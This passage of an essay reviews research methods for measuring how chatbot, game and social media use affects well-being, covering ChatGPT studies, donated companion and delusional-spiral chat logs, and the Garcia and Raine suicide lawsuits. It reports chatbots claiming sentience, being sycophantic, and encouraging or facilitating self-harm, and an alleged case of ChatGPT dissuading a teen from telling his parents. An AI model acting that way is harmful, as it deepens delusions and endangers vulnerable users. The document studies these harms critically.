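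The survey was mainly about whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, not how their lives were going. One question, about whether using ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with others, came closer. But users can answer it correctly only if they know what they would have wanted without ChatGPT.

### A few users with most of the emotional conversations

Emotional use was very unevenly spread, even among power users. The researchers looked at about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. For most classifiers, most of them triggered the classifier rarely or never, for instance in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. The people in the top tenth could differ from one classifier to another.

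This makes averages misleading. Suppose 90 of 100 users show a sign of dependence in 0.5% of their conversations, and the other ten show it in 40%. The average is about 4.5%, which describes neither group well. Now suppose ChatGPT lowers the well-being of those ten by one point on a ten-point scale, a considerable drop. The average for all 100 falls by only a tenth of a point, which would be hard to detect in most surveys.

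The researchers also fitted trend lines to power users' labels over time. Most lines were flat or falling, and a small number rose. A rising line could mean that ChatGPT was causing the increase, or that something else in the person's life was, such as a divorce. The researchers didn't know enough about the users to say which. They fitted lines only for people with at least 14 days of use, which excluded about half of the power users, including anyone who used ChatGPT heavily for a week and then quit.

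### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the second part, in which researchers could ask participants about their lives outside the app. They recruited 2,539 people online, gave them new ChatGPT accounts and asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who finished received $100 each.

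The study randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes of conversation with three kinds of topic. Participants used text only, a voice with a neutral manner, or a voice with a more engaging manner. They discussed personal matters, such as a treasured memory, practical matters, such as budgeting, or whatever they liked.

The trial had four main outcomes, all self-reported: loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it. The researchers measured the first two at the start and end of the month. They first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so the baseline for those two includes any attachment that formed during that week.

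Questions about loneliness and friends cover the time between chats, which logs don't record. That makes them a real improvement on message counts, but they are still fairly imprecise. On the standard version of the socializing scale, people report how many relatives and friends they see or hear from at least once a month. Ruth could skip her Thursday call to Ines and give the same answer. Participants in the trial also reported their mood every day, but right after the required chat, so someone who chatted at 8 p.m. and felt fine, then felt awful at 3 a.m., would have reported feeling fine.

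### What the random draw showed

A revised version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports that the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effects on the four outcomes, even though the conversations differed between conditions.

This is less favorable to voice than the earlier account in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which adjusted for time spent chatting and reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users. That adjustment is risky because the type of chatbot can change how long people chat. Suppose an engaging voice keeps ordinary people talking for 20 minutes a day, but only lonely people type for that long. Comparing 20-minute talkers with 20-minute typers then means comparing ordinary people with lonely ones, and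 voice will seem to reduce loneliness even if it has no effect. There is a hint of this in the trial, where the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic.

The lack of significant effects doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless, because the trial compared versions of ChatGPT with each other and had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, and they also socialized less. Without such a group, nobody can tell how much of either change would have happened anyway. The researchers say they would want one if they ran the trial again.

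Another concern is that more than 60% of recruits didn't finish, and some may have quit because the chats upset them. But the groups that finished were similar in size, averaging 109 people with a minimum of 99, so no condition seems to have lost far more people than the others.

The trial was more successful at testing whether voice makes conversations more emotional, as the logs suggested. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most classifiers triggered between three and ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. When voice was assigned at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations. They concluded that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

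### Heavier use and worse outcomes

The trial's clearest result was a correlation: Fang and colleagues report that participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. According to the MIT Media Lab, the trial's purpose was to learn how particular features and types of use affect people. The researchers therefore randomly assigned how participants talked to ChatGPT and what about, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes.

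Long chats may well have displaced time with friends. But the same correlation would appear if people chatted more because they were already seeing less of their friends, or if something else, such as starting to work nights, caused both.

Isolation may have come first for at least some people in the trial. Participants who socialized less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Time spent using ChatGPT had a stronger but still modest correlation (−0.217) with the change in socializing over the month, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that change.

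The least sociable participants tended to become slightly more sociable, although one might expect the opposite from these two correlations. The researchers suggest that this may be regression to the mean, which happens because people with unusually low scores are often having an unusually bad time, and on average score closer to normal when asked again.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, to compare people who began at the same level, and found that longer use still predicted less socializing at the end. This counts against the simplest reverse explanation, that people who were already isolated just used ChatGPT more. But the adjustment can't account for events during the month. Suppose a participant with a normal starting score is left by their partner in week two, and the breakup leads them to use ChatGPT more and socialize less. The adjusted analysis will still show heavy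 use predicting a decline.

In its summary of the research, OpenAI called the correlations with extended daily use "not causal". This is a little too strong if it means the use did no harm. The trial can't show that heavy use made people worse off, but its results are compatible with serious harm to some of the heaviest users. Surveys that follow people over time can help show whether changes in use or changes in well-being tend to come first, as in work by Folk and Dunn that PsyPost describes.

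### Assigned use and established users

A future trial could assign the amount of use as well, such as five minutes a day for half the participants and an hour a day for the rest. That would be a much better test of whether an extra 55 minutes of ChatGPT a day is bad for people. It would still provide fairly little evidence about people who have talked to ChatGPT every night for two years.

Nearly 70% of participants in the 2025 trial had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. Their accounts were new, so ChatGPT had no stored history of their lives to draw on. Those with voice couldn't choose which one they heard, and many participants had to discuss topics they might not have cared about. The researchers expect most emotional use to be voluntary, so they think these constraints probably weakened any effects. Most participants used ChatGPT for roughly the required minimum of 140 minutes over the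 whole study, and some power users probably talk to it for longer than that in a day.

Long-established users may also have rearranged their lives around the chatbot. They may have stopped calling friends or forgotten how to write a difficult email alone, changes that take longer than a 28-day trial. But established users also liked the product enough to stay, while a trial that assigns use will include some people who would otherwise have quit in the first week. The effects on the two groups could differ in either direction. Researchers have since studied a different question by taking AI away from people who already relied on it.

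Rare harms are hard to detect in any trial of this size. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week. At that rate, a group of 981 people split across nine conditions would include one or two such users.

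## Donated chat histories and court records of serious harm

Anthropic's researchers had to analyze each conversation separately, but users can export months of chats and give them to researchers, who can read the messages and follow one person over time. With Ruth's history, they could connect the complaint the chatbot drafted on Tuesday with the manager's cold reply on Wednesday, but they still wouldn't see that she didn't call Ines.

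### Companion chats from 110 adults

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied donated conversations from Replika and Character.AI, whose chatbots act as friends, partners or fictional characters. They looked for 14 behaviors that indicate emotional overreliance and that a reader could recognize in a message. Emotional overreliance is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that becomes intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy. They also looked for 35 kinds of relational harm, from anger to divorce, which they defined as bad outcomes that arise within or through the user's relationship with the chatbot.

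Three to five people coded each transcript, and a label counted only if most of them agreed. The coders counted a problem the user mentioned, such as trouble at work, as harm only if the conversation linked it to the chatbot.

Of the 114 conversations, 72 (63.2%) contained at least one sign of overreliance, and 12 (10.5%) contained at least one harm.

The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the two most common signs were treating the chatbot as a genuine companion and telling it about one's private life. Companion apps are largely meant for both, and the researchers don't consider either harmful in itself. Signs of overreliance appeared in 9.8% of users' messages, and five transcripts contained 61% of those messages, so heavy emotional use was concentrated in a few people here too.

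The second figure mostly reflects unhappiness during the chat. More than half of the 117 instances of harm were anger, distress or sadness. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him and was furious when it responded by asking his name. A woman felt worse after her chatbot recommended therapy, which she couldn't afford. Transcripts record moments like these well.

Chat histories are much worse at recording what happens in a person's life. The coders found no examples of 13 of the 35 harms, including depression, isolation, social exclusion and physical problems such as insomnia. Some of the 110 users may well have become isolated, but the coders could count this only if the user wrote about it and the conversation linked it to the chatbot.

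Two of the overreliance behaviors are also hard to detect unless the user mentions them. "Compulsive return" means that a user reports being unable to cut down and keeps coming back. The coders found it once, but they would not have counted someone who opened the app 40 times a day without mentioning it. The closest behavior to displacement is saying that the chatbot reduces one's need for other people, which the coders found five times. If a user stops calling friends but doesn't say so, there may be nothing to code. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and suggest that usage patterns over time and self-reports may capture these behaviors better.

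They also tested whether language models could detect the 14 behaviors automatically. At least one setup did satisfactorily on 12 of them, but no setup found any cases of the other two, compulsive return and reduced need for other people. There were only six examples of these two combined, so the models may be bad at detecting them or may have had too few chances.

Many of the histories were also very short. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable timestamps, the median history spanned about two and a half hours (0.1 days) and contained two sessions. These figures include chats that were purely role play, which the researchers later removed. The average was 92.4 days because a few people donated very long histories. Some of the others may have tried the app once, and some may have donated one chat out of many. Either way, a few hours of messages is too little for a researcher to see a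 habit form or a friendship lapse.

### Nineteen people in delusional spirals

The logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* are far longer, with 391,562 messages across 19 participants. The researchers found the participants through a survey that asked for volunteers and through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them. For the 11 participants whose logs had dates, the records cover between 11 months and almost three years. One participant and their chatbot exchanged 121,415 messages, 31% of the study's total, over 583 days, or about 208 a day.

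The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming that the chatbot was conscious. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to every message. It labeled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. It labeled 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient, and more than 70% as sycophantic in some way. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. The researchers allow that romance may have kept people talking, and also that people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic.

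The percentages are probably too high. To test the model, the researchers had people check 280 randomly chosen messages, each for one code. The model applied the code to 49 messages, but most of the readers disagreed on 30 of them. The readers applied it to only 25 messages in total, about half as many. For the two most sensitive codes, two researchers checked every message the model had flagged and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

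A bigger limitation is that everyone in the study had been in a delusional spiral. Without a comparison group, the researchers can't tell which behaviors distinguish these 19 logs from harmless conversations. For example, the study counts restating what the user has said as sycophancy, but chatbots also do this in plenty of harmless conversations.

In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. But if spirals are rare, most users who receive such a claim may not be in one, so using the codes as warning signs could produce many false alarms. Anthropic's and OpenAI's counts have the same problem. The researchers say their codes describe these participants and can't diagnose anyone else.

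The researchers also had no official diagnoses or measurements of participants' mental health, and some of the logs were incomplete. They could see that a user believed he had invented faster-than-light travel, but not whether he met the criteria for psychosis, when he became ill or whether he has recovered. One participant died by suicide. The researchers learned about the damage to others' careers and relationships largely from participants' own accounts.

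Donated logs are more useful for testing chatbots, which doesn't require knowing what happened to the user. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that newer chatbots tested on them still showed behavior characteristic of the spirals.

### Who donates, and who can't

The researchers who collected the Replika and Character.AI conversations surveyed 303 users, of whom 167 agreed to share their chats. The later analysis excluded 37 who had sent only screenshots and 20 whose chats were purely role play, leaving 110. People with the most embarrassing conversations may have been the least willing to share them, in which case the study understates overreliance. But people who love their chatbot may also have been unusually keen to take part, which would lead the study to overstate it.

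Selection is more severe for delusions. The spirals study used a survey to recruit people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. A man who still believes that he and his chatbot have discovered a new branch of mathematics is unlikely to volunteer. The study therefore mostly includes people who came to see their experience as harmful, plus a few whose relatives provided the logs.

Relatives can also report things that the user doesn't notice or won't admit. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports of harm submitted to the Human Line Project, 95 from users themselves and 90 from other people, mainly relatives and partners. Social isolation came up in 56.8% of the reports and job loss in 16.8%, while the coders of the companion chats found no isolation in any of the 114 conversations. The two samples are too different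 to compare directly, since everyone who wrote to the Human Line Project was reporting harm, but a partner could notice isolation that a transcript doesn't mention.

The gap between the two kinds of report was largest for isolation, at 53.9 percentage points (about 84% of reports from other people and 31% of those from users, calculated from the published totals). This doesn't prove that users overlook their own isolation, because the reports were about different people and relatives may write only about the most serious cases. The form for relatives also asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, which probably raised their figure. Nobody verified the reports, and Morrin and colleagues warn that they can't show how common these harms are or whether chatbots caused them.

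Four of the reports from other people described a death by suicide. In such cases, only someone else can provide the chats or describe what was happening at home, and some families have done both in court.

### Garcia and Raine

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, she alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrew from offline activities. She alleges that he spent more and more time alone in his room and quit his school's basketball team. Her complaint quotes chats in which he told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

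If these allegations are true, the company had the chats and his mother knew about the basketball team, but neither had the other's information. Together, the two would have been far more alarming than either alone.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. In a passage of its motion quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that the First Amendment bars the claims because they concern harm from speech. It also argued that product liability law doesn't cover a service like Character.AI, and that Garcia had not shown that it owed her son a legal duty. The judge let the case proceed and treated the app as a product for the purposes of the claim, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). At that stage, the judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. In January 2026, the parties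 told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no trial has tested the allegations.

Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents. They have said they found the conversations on his phone only after he died. The log allegedly contained the most important facts while he was alive, but the people who could have helped him didn't have it.

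On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn’t make a hard moment worse" and listed safeguards it hoped to improve, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In its formal answer that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and gave the court the transcripts under seal.

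Both sides have Adam's chats and disagree about what they show. A full history can show whether, and how often, ChatGPT told him to seek help, but not what he would have done without ChatGPT, which is the main thing a court needs to know to decide whether ChatGPT caused his death.

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. In August, a judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, a fairly early step in a case of this kind (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October, eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

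Complaints are also a biased source, since lawyers choose the passages most likely to win. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the motion to join the cases "a partisan presentation". OpenAI's answer is partisan too. But court cases have a big advantage over donated data because each side can demand documents from the other. If the *Raine* case reaches that stage, it could reveal what OpenAI's systems detected and what its staff knew, which no user can export.

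### Warning signs already in the log

The Raines allege that OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. They also allege that the company could have cut off these conversations with technology it already used when people asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to. If so, OpenAI could have learned from its own records, without a survey or diary study, that he was in danger, and it failed to act on them.

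Better measurement would help a company that doesn't know its users are losing touch with their friends, but it would not fix a failure to act on existing records. Once a company's software has flagged hundreds of messages from one teenager, the company needs to decide what happens after a flag, who is responsible for it and how quickly they must respond. Even if OpenAI had surveyed Adam every evening, his answers might have become more warnings that nobody acted on.

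There is also evidence of this outside the lawsuits. In the spirals study, when users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These users had told the chatbot about their suicidal thoughts, so missing data about their offline lives can't explain the failures.

Warnings are easier to recognize after a death than before one. OpenAI's estimates imply that more than a million users show signs of suicidal planning each week, and the vast majority of them will not die by suicide that week. The company has made a similar argument in another case, over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according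 to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

This is a reasonable argument against calling the police about every dark remark, but a much weaker one against milder responses. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the more intrusive an intervention is, the more evidence a company should need. Giving a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a single message can be enough evidence. Telling a teenager's parents could put the teenager at risk in some families, so a company would want stronger evidence first. Hundreds of flagged messages from one account would be much stronger evidence than one, and a company can count them without knowing anything about the user's life outside the app.

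## Video games: company play logs joined to players' reports

Donated chats and court files cover fairly few people, many of them already in serious trouble. But since 2020, video game companies have given researchers the play logs of thousands of ordinary players, and the researchers have asked the same players how they were feeling. OpenAI and Anthropic later linked surveys to chatbot logs in a similar way.

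### Two games and a small positive correlation

Most earlier research on gaming and well-being relied on players' own estimates of how much they played. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) instead used play logs from Electronic Arts and Nintendo of America. The companies emailed survey invitations to adult players of two games, the cartoon shooter Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville and the gentler Animal Crossing: New Horizons. A coded ID linked each player's survey to their play record without revealing who they were.

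Electronic Arts invited 250,000 players to take the survey and 518 (0.21%) finished it, while Nintendo invited 342,825 and 6,011 (1.75%) responded. Only 471 of the Electronic Arts respondents and 2,756 of the Nintendo respondents had matching play records. The survey asked players how often they had felt each of six positive and six negative feelings in the past two weeks, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each player's score is their average for the positive feelings minus their average for the negative ones, so it falls between −6 and 6.

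People who had played more felt slightly better. Ten extra hours of play over the two weeks was associated with well-being that was 0.10 standard deviations higher for Plants vs. Zombies and 0.06 higher for Animal Crossing. (A standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between people.) Play time accounted for about 1% of the variation in well-being. Even if the link were entirely causal, an Animal Crossing player would need about 80 extra hours in two weeks to gain half a standard deviation, which by one estimate is the smallest improvement people notice.

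Johannes and colleagues did not claim that games make people happy. People who feel good may play more, and people with higher incomes may be both healthier and better able to afford a console. The surveys also took place during the pandemic, when people had fewer other things to do.

### Seven games over six weeks

*Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) followed a larger group of players over time. Seven publishers invited more than 5 million players of seven games, including Animal Crossing, the shooter Apex Legends and the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. No game had a response rate above 3%, but 38,935 active players took part. The researchers surveyed them up to three times, two weeks apart, asking the same questions about feelings and having them rate their lives from 0 to 10. The play records covered six weeks.

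The statistical model, a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, separates each player's usual levels of play and well-being from deviations from those levels. It estimates whether people who played more than usual in one two-week period felt better or worse than usual in the next. This is a within-person effect, meaning how a person's outcome changes when their own use changes.

Time spent playing had almost no effect on well-being. An extra hour of play a day predicted a rise of 0.03 points in the feelings score, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.16, and a fall of 0.04 points in the life rating. Vuorre and colleagues estimated that the smallest change in feelings a person would notice is about 0.26 points, and that the average player would have to play 10 more hours a day to notice a difference. Well-being had almost no effect on later play either.

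The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because the correlation in the first was tiny. The remaining difference may come partly from whom they compared. Suppose Priya has free evenings, plays for two hours a day and has a feelings score of 3, while Tom works two jobs, plays for half an hour a day and scores 1. The first study compared different people, such as Priya and Tom, so in this example it would find that people who play more feel better. The second compared Priya with herself over time. If she plays for three hours a day next month and still scores 3, playing more has not made her feel better.

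This can't be the whole explanation, because the second study also found no clear link between how much people generally played and how happy they generally were. The different mix of games, the timing of the pandemic or the first study's very low response rates may account for the rest.

A within-person comparison also has limits. If Priya takes a week off work, the holiday may make her both play more and feel better. Reports collected two weeks apart will miss a bad mood that lasts an evening.

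Attrition is another concern. About 38,600 of the active players joined at the first survey, but only about 11,100 answered the third, and those who dropped out had reported lower life satisfaction. Vuorre and colleagues tested how different assumptions about the missing answers changed the result. Extra play seemed to improve well-being if the missing players felt worse than similar players who answered, and to reduce it if they felt better. The near-zero result therefore depends on an assumption about the missing players that nobody can check.

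The researchers also excluded more than 50,000 people who answered at least one well-being question but had no recorded play during the study. This makes sense in a study of active players, but some of those people may have quit because the game was bad for them. The researchers at least had these people's answers, which Ruth's chatbot company did not.

### How badly people estimate their own use

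Johannes and colleagues used the logs to check players' estimates of their own play time. Animal Crossing players overestimated their two-week total by only half an hour on average, but individual errors were large in both directions, with a standard deviation of almost 16 hours. For Plants vs. Zombies, the link between play time and well-being was clear in the logs but not in players' estimates.

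Errors like these are common. The meta-analysis *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons of logged and self-reported use from 44 studies, with about 52,000 participants. The correlation between the two was 0.38, so one accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other. In a set of 49 comparisons of average use, the self-reported average was within 5% of the logged one only three times. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers can't correct for the error by subtracting a standard amount.

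Scores on questionnaires about problematic use correlated even less with logged use, at 0.25. The questionnaires probably measure something other than how much people use a product, so a high score doesn't show that someone is a heavy user.

The comparisons mostly covered phone and social media use, and none covered chatbots. But there is little reason to think people estimate their chatbot use much better. Parry and colleagues note that people have trouble recalling frequent habits when they mix them with other activities, and many people use chatbots in short bursts while doing something else.

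If the errors are random, they make real effects look smaller. Suppose the true correlation between hours with a chatbot and loneliness is 0.30. If people's estimates have a correlation of 0.38 with their actual hours, a survey would on average show a correlation of about 0.11 (0.30 × 0.38). Detecting it would take roughly seven times as many participants as a study that used logged hours. A survey that finds no link between self-reported chatbot use and loneliness is therefore fairly weak evidence that there isn't one.

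Errors can also make two things look linked when they aren't. Suppose everyone chats for 30 minutes a day, but lonely people feel guilty about it and report an hour. In a survey, lonely people will appear to use chatbots twice as much as everyone else. Parry and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of error is a real possibility, including a study in which people's accuracy depended on their well-being.

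### Play on other platforms

Logs are better than memory for measuring use of one product, but many people use several products. The studies by Johannes and Vuorre had records of only one game per player, which can hide an effect.

Suppose a man plays video games for two hours every evening, on a Nintendo Switch one night and a PlayStation the next, and loses half an hour of sleep each time. Nintendo's log shows play only on the Switch nights. A researcher who compares those nights with the others will find that he sleeps equally badly on both, and may conclude that gaming doesn't affect his sleep. Similarly, Ruth's first chatbot company would count Friday as a day without AI, although she talked to a competitor's chatbot that day.

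Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025) partly fixed this in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* by collecting play records for 150 Switch games from 703 American adults. Hours played had no clear relationship with well-being, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. The records were still far from complete. Switch players used 1.8 other platforms on average, and Nintendo supplied data only for games that it or close partners published, which left out 37% of Switch play.

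*Open Play*, by Ballou, Földes and colleagues, describes a project that combined more sources: logs from Nintendo, Xbox and the PC games store Steam, along with screenshots of phone use. The 1,978 British and American adults who answered at least one survey could complete six over 12 weeks, and the Americans could also complete a short daily survey for 30 days.

The software kept records much more reliably than the participants did. Participants missed 58% of the daily surveys and 41% of the fortnightly ones. Those who agreed to send phone screenshots provided no usable ones for more than half of the days. The Steam records, which required no effort after the first day, were 97.5% complete.

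Even complete records can overstate how long people play. In about a fifth of the hours in which someone used Steam, the raw log showed more than 60 minutes of play because people had left several games running at once. The project also had no data from PlayStation, which has roughly 19% of the gaming market.

### What hours of play leave out

With both logs and surveys, researchers could study what happened after people stopped playing. *Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults* (Földes, 2026) used the Open Play data to examine play between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Each extra 10 minutes of late-night play per day was associated with a 0.9 percentage point higher chance of reporting bad sleep, but late-night play had no meaningful link with hours slept, daytime sleepiness or well-being.

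In the daily surveys, people who habitually played late reported worse sleep than others, but they did not clearly sleep worse than usual after playing more than usual late at night. This might mean that people who sleep badly are more likely to play at night, not that the games keep them awake. Similarly, Ruth might send messages at 1:30 a.m. because she already sleeps badly, or the messaging might keep her awake.

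Open Play also collected data on whether gaming displaced other activities. In *All BANG, little buck*, Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2026) analyzed daily surveys in which 555 Americans said what they would most likely have done if they hadn't played their most recent game. In 40% of about 14,000 answers, they named something important, such as sleep, exercise, work or seeing friends. At those times, they felt only slightly less in control, capable and connected to others, by 0.06 points on a seven-point scale.

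Ballou and colleagues warn that this is a coarse measure, since people may misremember or make excuses. If someone had asked Ruth on Thursday what she would otherwise have done, she might well have said she would have rung Ines, but she couldn't have known how she would have felt after the call.

How people experienced their play seemed to matter more than how long they played. In the seven-game study, players who found a game more enjoyable and freely chosen than usual later rated their lives slightly higher. In the Nintendo study, people who thought gaming supported other parts of their lives, such as work and relationships, reported higher well-being. The Nintendo result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cheerful person may rate both their gaming and their well-being more positively.

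In the talk *Nutrition, Not Calories*, Ballou (2026) compared counting hours of play to counting calories, which is easy but doesn't show whether a diet is healthy. Counting hours of chatbot use has the same problem. An hour of help with a spreadsheet and an hour of going over a quarrel at 1 a.m. both count as 60 minutes. Chatbot companies can measure more than time, because their logs also contain the conversations. OpenAI's classifiers for emotional use, for example, can separate these two hours.

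### Could a small average hide serious harm?

Vuorre and colleagues conclude that limiting or promoting play based only on how long people play seems neither to help nor to harm them. That may be true on average but badly wrong for some players.

Suppose an extra hour of play a day lowers the feelings score of 5% of players by one point, about four times the smallest change they would notice, and raises everyone else's by 0.084 points, which nobody would notice. The average effect would then be a rise of 0.03 points, the same as the study found, even though about 1,950 people in a sample of that size would be harmed. The researchers estimated an average effect for each game, not each player, so they can't rule this out.

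Rarer harms would be even harder to find, as in OpenAI's four-week trial. If games seriously harmed one player in 1,000, a random sample of this size would include only about 39 such players. The actual sample could include fewer, because people in serious trouble may ignore a survey invitation or drop out.

None of this shows that games harm a minority of players. The average would be the same if an extra hour raised every player's score by 0.03 points. Vuorre and colleagues call for research on players who may be affected differently, but three surveys per person are too few to distinguish a player harmed by a game from one who had a bad month. Social media researchers have looked for such differences by surveying the same people dozens of times.

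## Experience sampling and diaries: asking people in daily life

Since about 2019, a group of Dutch researchers has repeatedly asked teenagers during the day how they feel and whether they have just been on social media. This method, which psychologists call experience sampling, uses short, repeated surveys in daily life that ask about the present or the last few hours. The surveys arrive whether or not the person has opened a particular app, so the answers can cover time that a usage log doesn't record.

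### Six surveys a day

Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) followed 63 students aged 14 and 15 for a week and reported the results in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*. An app on the students' own phones sent six two-minute surveys a day at random times within set periods. On school days, one came before school, two during breaks and three after school, and students usually had half an hour to respond. Each time, they answered "How happy do you feel right now?" on a scale from 1 to 7 and reported how many minutes of the past hour they had spent on each of three platforms, usually including Instagram and WhatsApp. They reported active use, such as sending messages, separately from passive use, such as looking at other people's posts.

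Students answered about 35 of their 42 surveys on average. In nearly a third of the 2,155 survey responses (roughly 700), the student hadn't used any of the three platforms in the past hour, so the platforms' logs would have no record of those moments.

On average, teenage students were about as happy after using social media as at other times. But when Beyens and colleagues estimated the link between passive use and happiness for each student separately, it varied a lot. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as feeling better and one below −0.1 as feeling worse. By that standard, 46% of students (28) felt better after passive use, 10% (6) felt worse, and 44% (27) felt neither.

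### Separating one person's ups and downs from differences between people

A small invented data set shows how this kind of analysis works. Suppose four teenagers each answer ten surveys.

| | Surveys that follow social media use | Happiness after use | Happiness at other times | Difference | Average happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Bram | 4 | 6 | 5 | +1 | 5.4 |
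| Chloe | 6 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 4.4 |
| Daan | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |

Across all 40 answers, happiness averages 4.6 after social media use and 5.3 at other times. Most of this gap, which makes social media look harmful, exists because the heavier users are less happy in general. Daan gives eight of the 20 answers that follow use, and he rates his happiness 4 whatever he is doing.

To find the within-person effect, the analyst subtracts each person's average from their answers. Chloe's average is 4.4, and her answers are 0.4 below it after she uses social media and 0.6 above it at other times, a difference of one point. Bram's answers are one point higher after he uses social media, and Anna's and Daan's show no difference. The four differences average zero, so the apparent harm disappears in the within-person comparison.

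Chloe still feels a full point worse after using social media, though, and the average of zero hides both her loss and Bram's gain.

Real data can show the same patterns. *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects* (Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers, 2024) describes a larger study of 387 teenagers, each sent 126 surveys over three weeks. Teenagers who browsed social media more were slightly less happy than those who browsed less (a standardized effect of −0.12, where 0 means no link), but on average, teenagers were no less happy than usual after browsing more than usual (0.00). The two kinds of comparison can even give opposite results. In another of the group's analyses, teenagers who used Instagram more with close friends felt closer to their friends than other teenagers did, yet on average, teenagers felt slightly less close than usual after using it more than usual. Perhaps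 people with close friends message them a lot, especially when they are apart.

### Did the teenagers really differ?

The claim that social media makes some teenagers happier and others unhappier has drawn sustained criticism, much of it from researchers who also worked on the video game studies. Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *How should we investigate variation*, argue that some variation is expected because almost no psychological effect is the same for everyone. The variation matters only if people differ by more than chance would produce, and by enough to care about. They also think an average of zero is more likely to come from a true effect near zero, with random variation around it, than from harms and benefits that happen to cancel out.

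Chance is a serious problem when each person gives only a few dozen answers. If Chloe failed a math test on a day when she had also scrolled, that day could account for much of her apparent loss. In *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025) reanalyzed the data from the 63 students with chance in mind, looking for students whose happiness after passive use clearly differed by at least 0.14 points, roughly the smallest change people notice on such a scale. They found one, who felt better. For the other 62, the data couldn't show whether the effect was good, bad or negligible.

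Social media may still have affected the 62. Vuorre and colleagues also estimated that 23% of the wider population feel worse after passive use, more than twice the original 10%. The original figure came from counting individual estimates, which the statistical model had pulled towards the average because each was very uncertain. That adjustment is sensible for judging one student, but it makes the students in a group look more alike than they are. The new figure allows for this, and its plausible range is 8% to 39%. The critics' analysis therefore suggests that harm could be more common than Beyens and colleagues reported, though it also shows more uncertainty about how common.

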